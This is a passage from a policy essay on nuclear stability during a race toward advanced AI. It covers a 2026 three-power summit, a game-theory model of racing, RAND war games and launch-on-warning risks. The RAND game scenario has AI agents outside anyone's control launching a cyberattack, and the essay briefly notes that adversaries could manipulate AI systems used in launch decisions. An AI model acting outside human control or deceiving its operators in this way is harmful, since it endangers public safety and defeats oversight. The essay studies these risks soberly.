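The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they declared that states must never fight a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also covers the planned dialogue.

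Trump wants a successor to New START that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, including retired ones. Fear of American AI would give China another reason to refuse, because a cap on its arsenal would make a disarming strike easier to plan. Zhang argues that the final size of China's force will depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. If so, the United States might achieve more by showing restraint in building those systems than by asking China to cap its arsenal.

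In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to keep missile defences very small, partly so that neither would have to fear losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite. A similar treaty could limit interceptors in orbit, which are also easy to count. It would not cover software, and the United States would have to give up much of Golden Dome.

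An agreement to slow AI itself is harder, since the leader gives up more than the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of racing see the choice. Each cell gives an outcome's value to the leader, then to the rival. They stress that the numbers only rank the outcomes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Leader races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

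Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the argument that rival states will both race because each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. They say this argument leaves out the danger that racing leads to a catastrophe for everyone.

A small extension shows how much that danger could matter. Suppose any race, by one state or both, has a probability q of a catastrophe worth −10 to each. If the rival holds back, the leader gets 3 by doing the same and

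4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q

by racing. Holding back is then better if q is above about 7 per cent. But if the rival is racing anyway, the leader still does better by joining in. Above 7 per cent, therefore, both a joint slowdown and a race are stable, and what each state does depends on what it thinks the other is doing. That makes inspection essential. A leader who put the risk at 2 per cent would still prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. But it would do better still by cheating while the rival held back, so the agreement would also need penalties for cheating.

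RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models several versions of the race to AGI as a game, then adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI with goals its makers did not intend. Those risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Delaney gives two more reasons a leader might agree to slow down. The American public does not seem to put a high priority on dominating China and very much wants to avoid a nuclear war. A president could also present the slowdown as a response to America's own safety worries instead of a concession. China would probably have to slow down as well, because sabotaging American AI while racing ahead would invite retaliation.

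A promise not to use a decisive advantage would be worth less, since nobody could enforce it once the leader had the advantage. Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI by training it never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. The rival would have to verify this inside the leader's most secret systems, and the leader might not want to limit its own options.

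### Riding out the transition

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy does not aim to win the AGI race or slow it down, and it requires neither threats against data centres nor a treaty. The model is the Cold War, when protected nuclear forces made a surprise attack less attractive and a temporary lead less frightening.

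A rival nuclear power could use the time to prepare its arsenal to survive the transition. It could protect its submarines and launchers, keep several independent ways to send orders, and test all of them against its own best AI. With this approach, it would not have to decide when another state's AI had become intolerable. But a state far behind in AI might not know what to protect itself against, and it would have to keep paying for defences even if no attack came.

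Rideout also conflicts with MAIM, because Frelinger and Mueller want AI systems to withstand attack and MAIM works only if rivals can disrupt them. Delaney even suggests that supporters of MAIM should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Few governments would accept that, particularly since it would make their models easier to steal.

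### What officials did in war games

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game that RAND ran six times to explore how the American government might react to AGI. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

Players who thought the first state to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even if these somewhat reduced stability with China. They also wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures to save time. Players more worried about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Both groups had trouble judging whether the claims about AGI were true.

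*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND game, in which players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin and later learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. RAND ran this game four times, in two-hour sessions designed for 10 to 16 players. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government whose nuclear command network began to fail would face the same problem with much less time.

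In both games the players advised an American president, so the results are weak evidence of how Chinese or Russian leaders would behave. RAND uses the exercises to find out what information and plans officials would want in a crisis, and ten sessions are too few to predict what a real government would do. But the games suggest that believing in a first-mover advantage can push officials towards confrontation before anyone knows whether it exists.

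### How the responses could cause a war

The quickest ways to protect a deterrent tend to be the most dangerous. Launch on warning costs little once a state has the satellites and missiles, but it leaves leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles, which the officer on duty correctly guessed was false. China's leaders might have about six minutes to make the same judgement if missiles were launched from nearby submarines.

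China may be preparing to launch missiles before an enemy strike lands. Kristensen and colleagues describe a 2021 exercise in which a Chinese missile battalion was told that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander launched immediately instead of trying to escape. Kristensen and colleagues do not know whether the unit was nuclear, and they caution that such training does not prove that China has adopted launch on warning.

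Keeping weapons ready also causes accidents. In the 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in 1968. Both crashes scattered plutonium, and the Air Force ended the flights after the second. Developing new weapons is dangerous too. In August 2019 an explosion in northern Russia killed at least five people working on what American officials believe was a Burevestnik.

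A state that fears losing its leaders or communications could let junior commanders launch on their own, or hand the decision to a machine. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, as the Dead Hand system appealed to the Soviet Union. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow this rule. They also warn that adversaries can manipulate AI systems. A state that automated its launch decisions out of fear of a rival with better AI would be especially vulnerable, because that rival would also be the best able to deceive its systems.

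Sensible precautions can look like preparations for an attack. If China sent out its launchers and fitted warheads to its missiles, the United States would see much the same activity whether China meant to deter an attack or to start one. An American president with a disarming strike nearly ready might decide to order it before the launchers scattered.

A government can also take these steps because of a threat that does not exist. In the early 1980s the KGB used a computer model to compare Soviet with American power, according to a declassified 1990 review by a US presidential advisory board. The United States was fixed at 100, and a Soviet score of 60 to 70 counted as safe. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The KGB had also told its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, which the United States was not planning. Historians disagree about how frightened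 Soviet leaders were. A future government could get a similar warning from a far more persuasive AI.

Suppose launch on warning cuts the yearly chance that a rival successfully attacks from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but adds a 0.5 per cent chance of accidental war. The total risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent, so the measure is worth taking. But if the true chance of an attack is only 0.1 per cent and the measure cuts it to 0.02 per cent, the total risk rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.52 per cent. The government might not be able to tell which case it is in.

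These risks add up over a long response window. A 1 per cent chance of accidental war each year comes to about 3 per cent over three years and 10 per cent over ten. A state could reduce the total by using the early years to build submarines and reliable communications, then dropping the riskier measures. If that cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent after the third year, the ten-year total would be less than 4 per cent.
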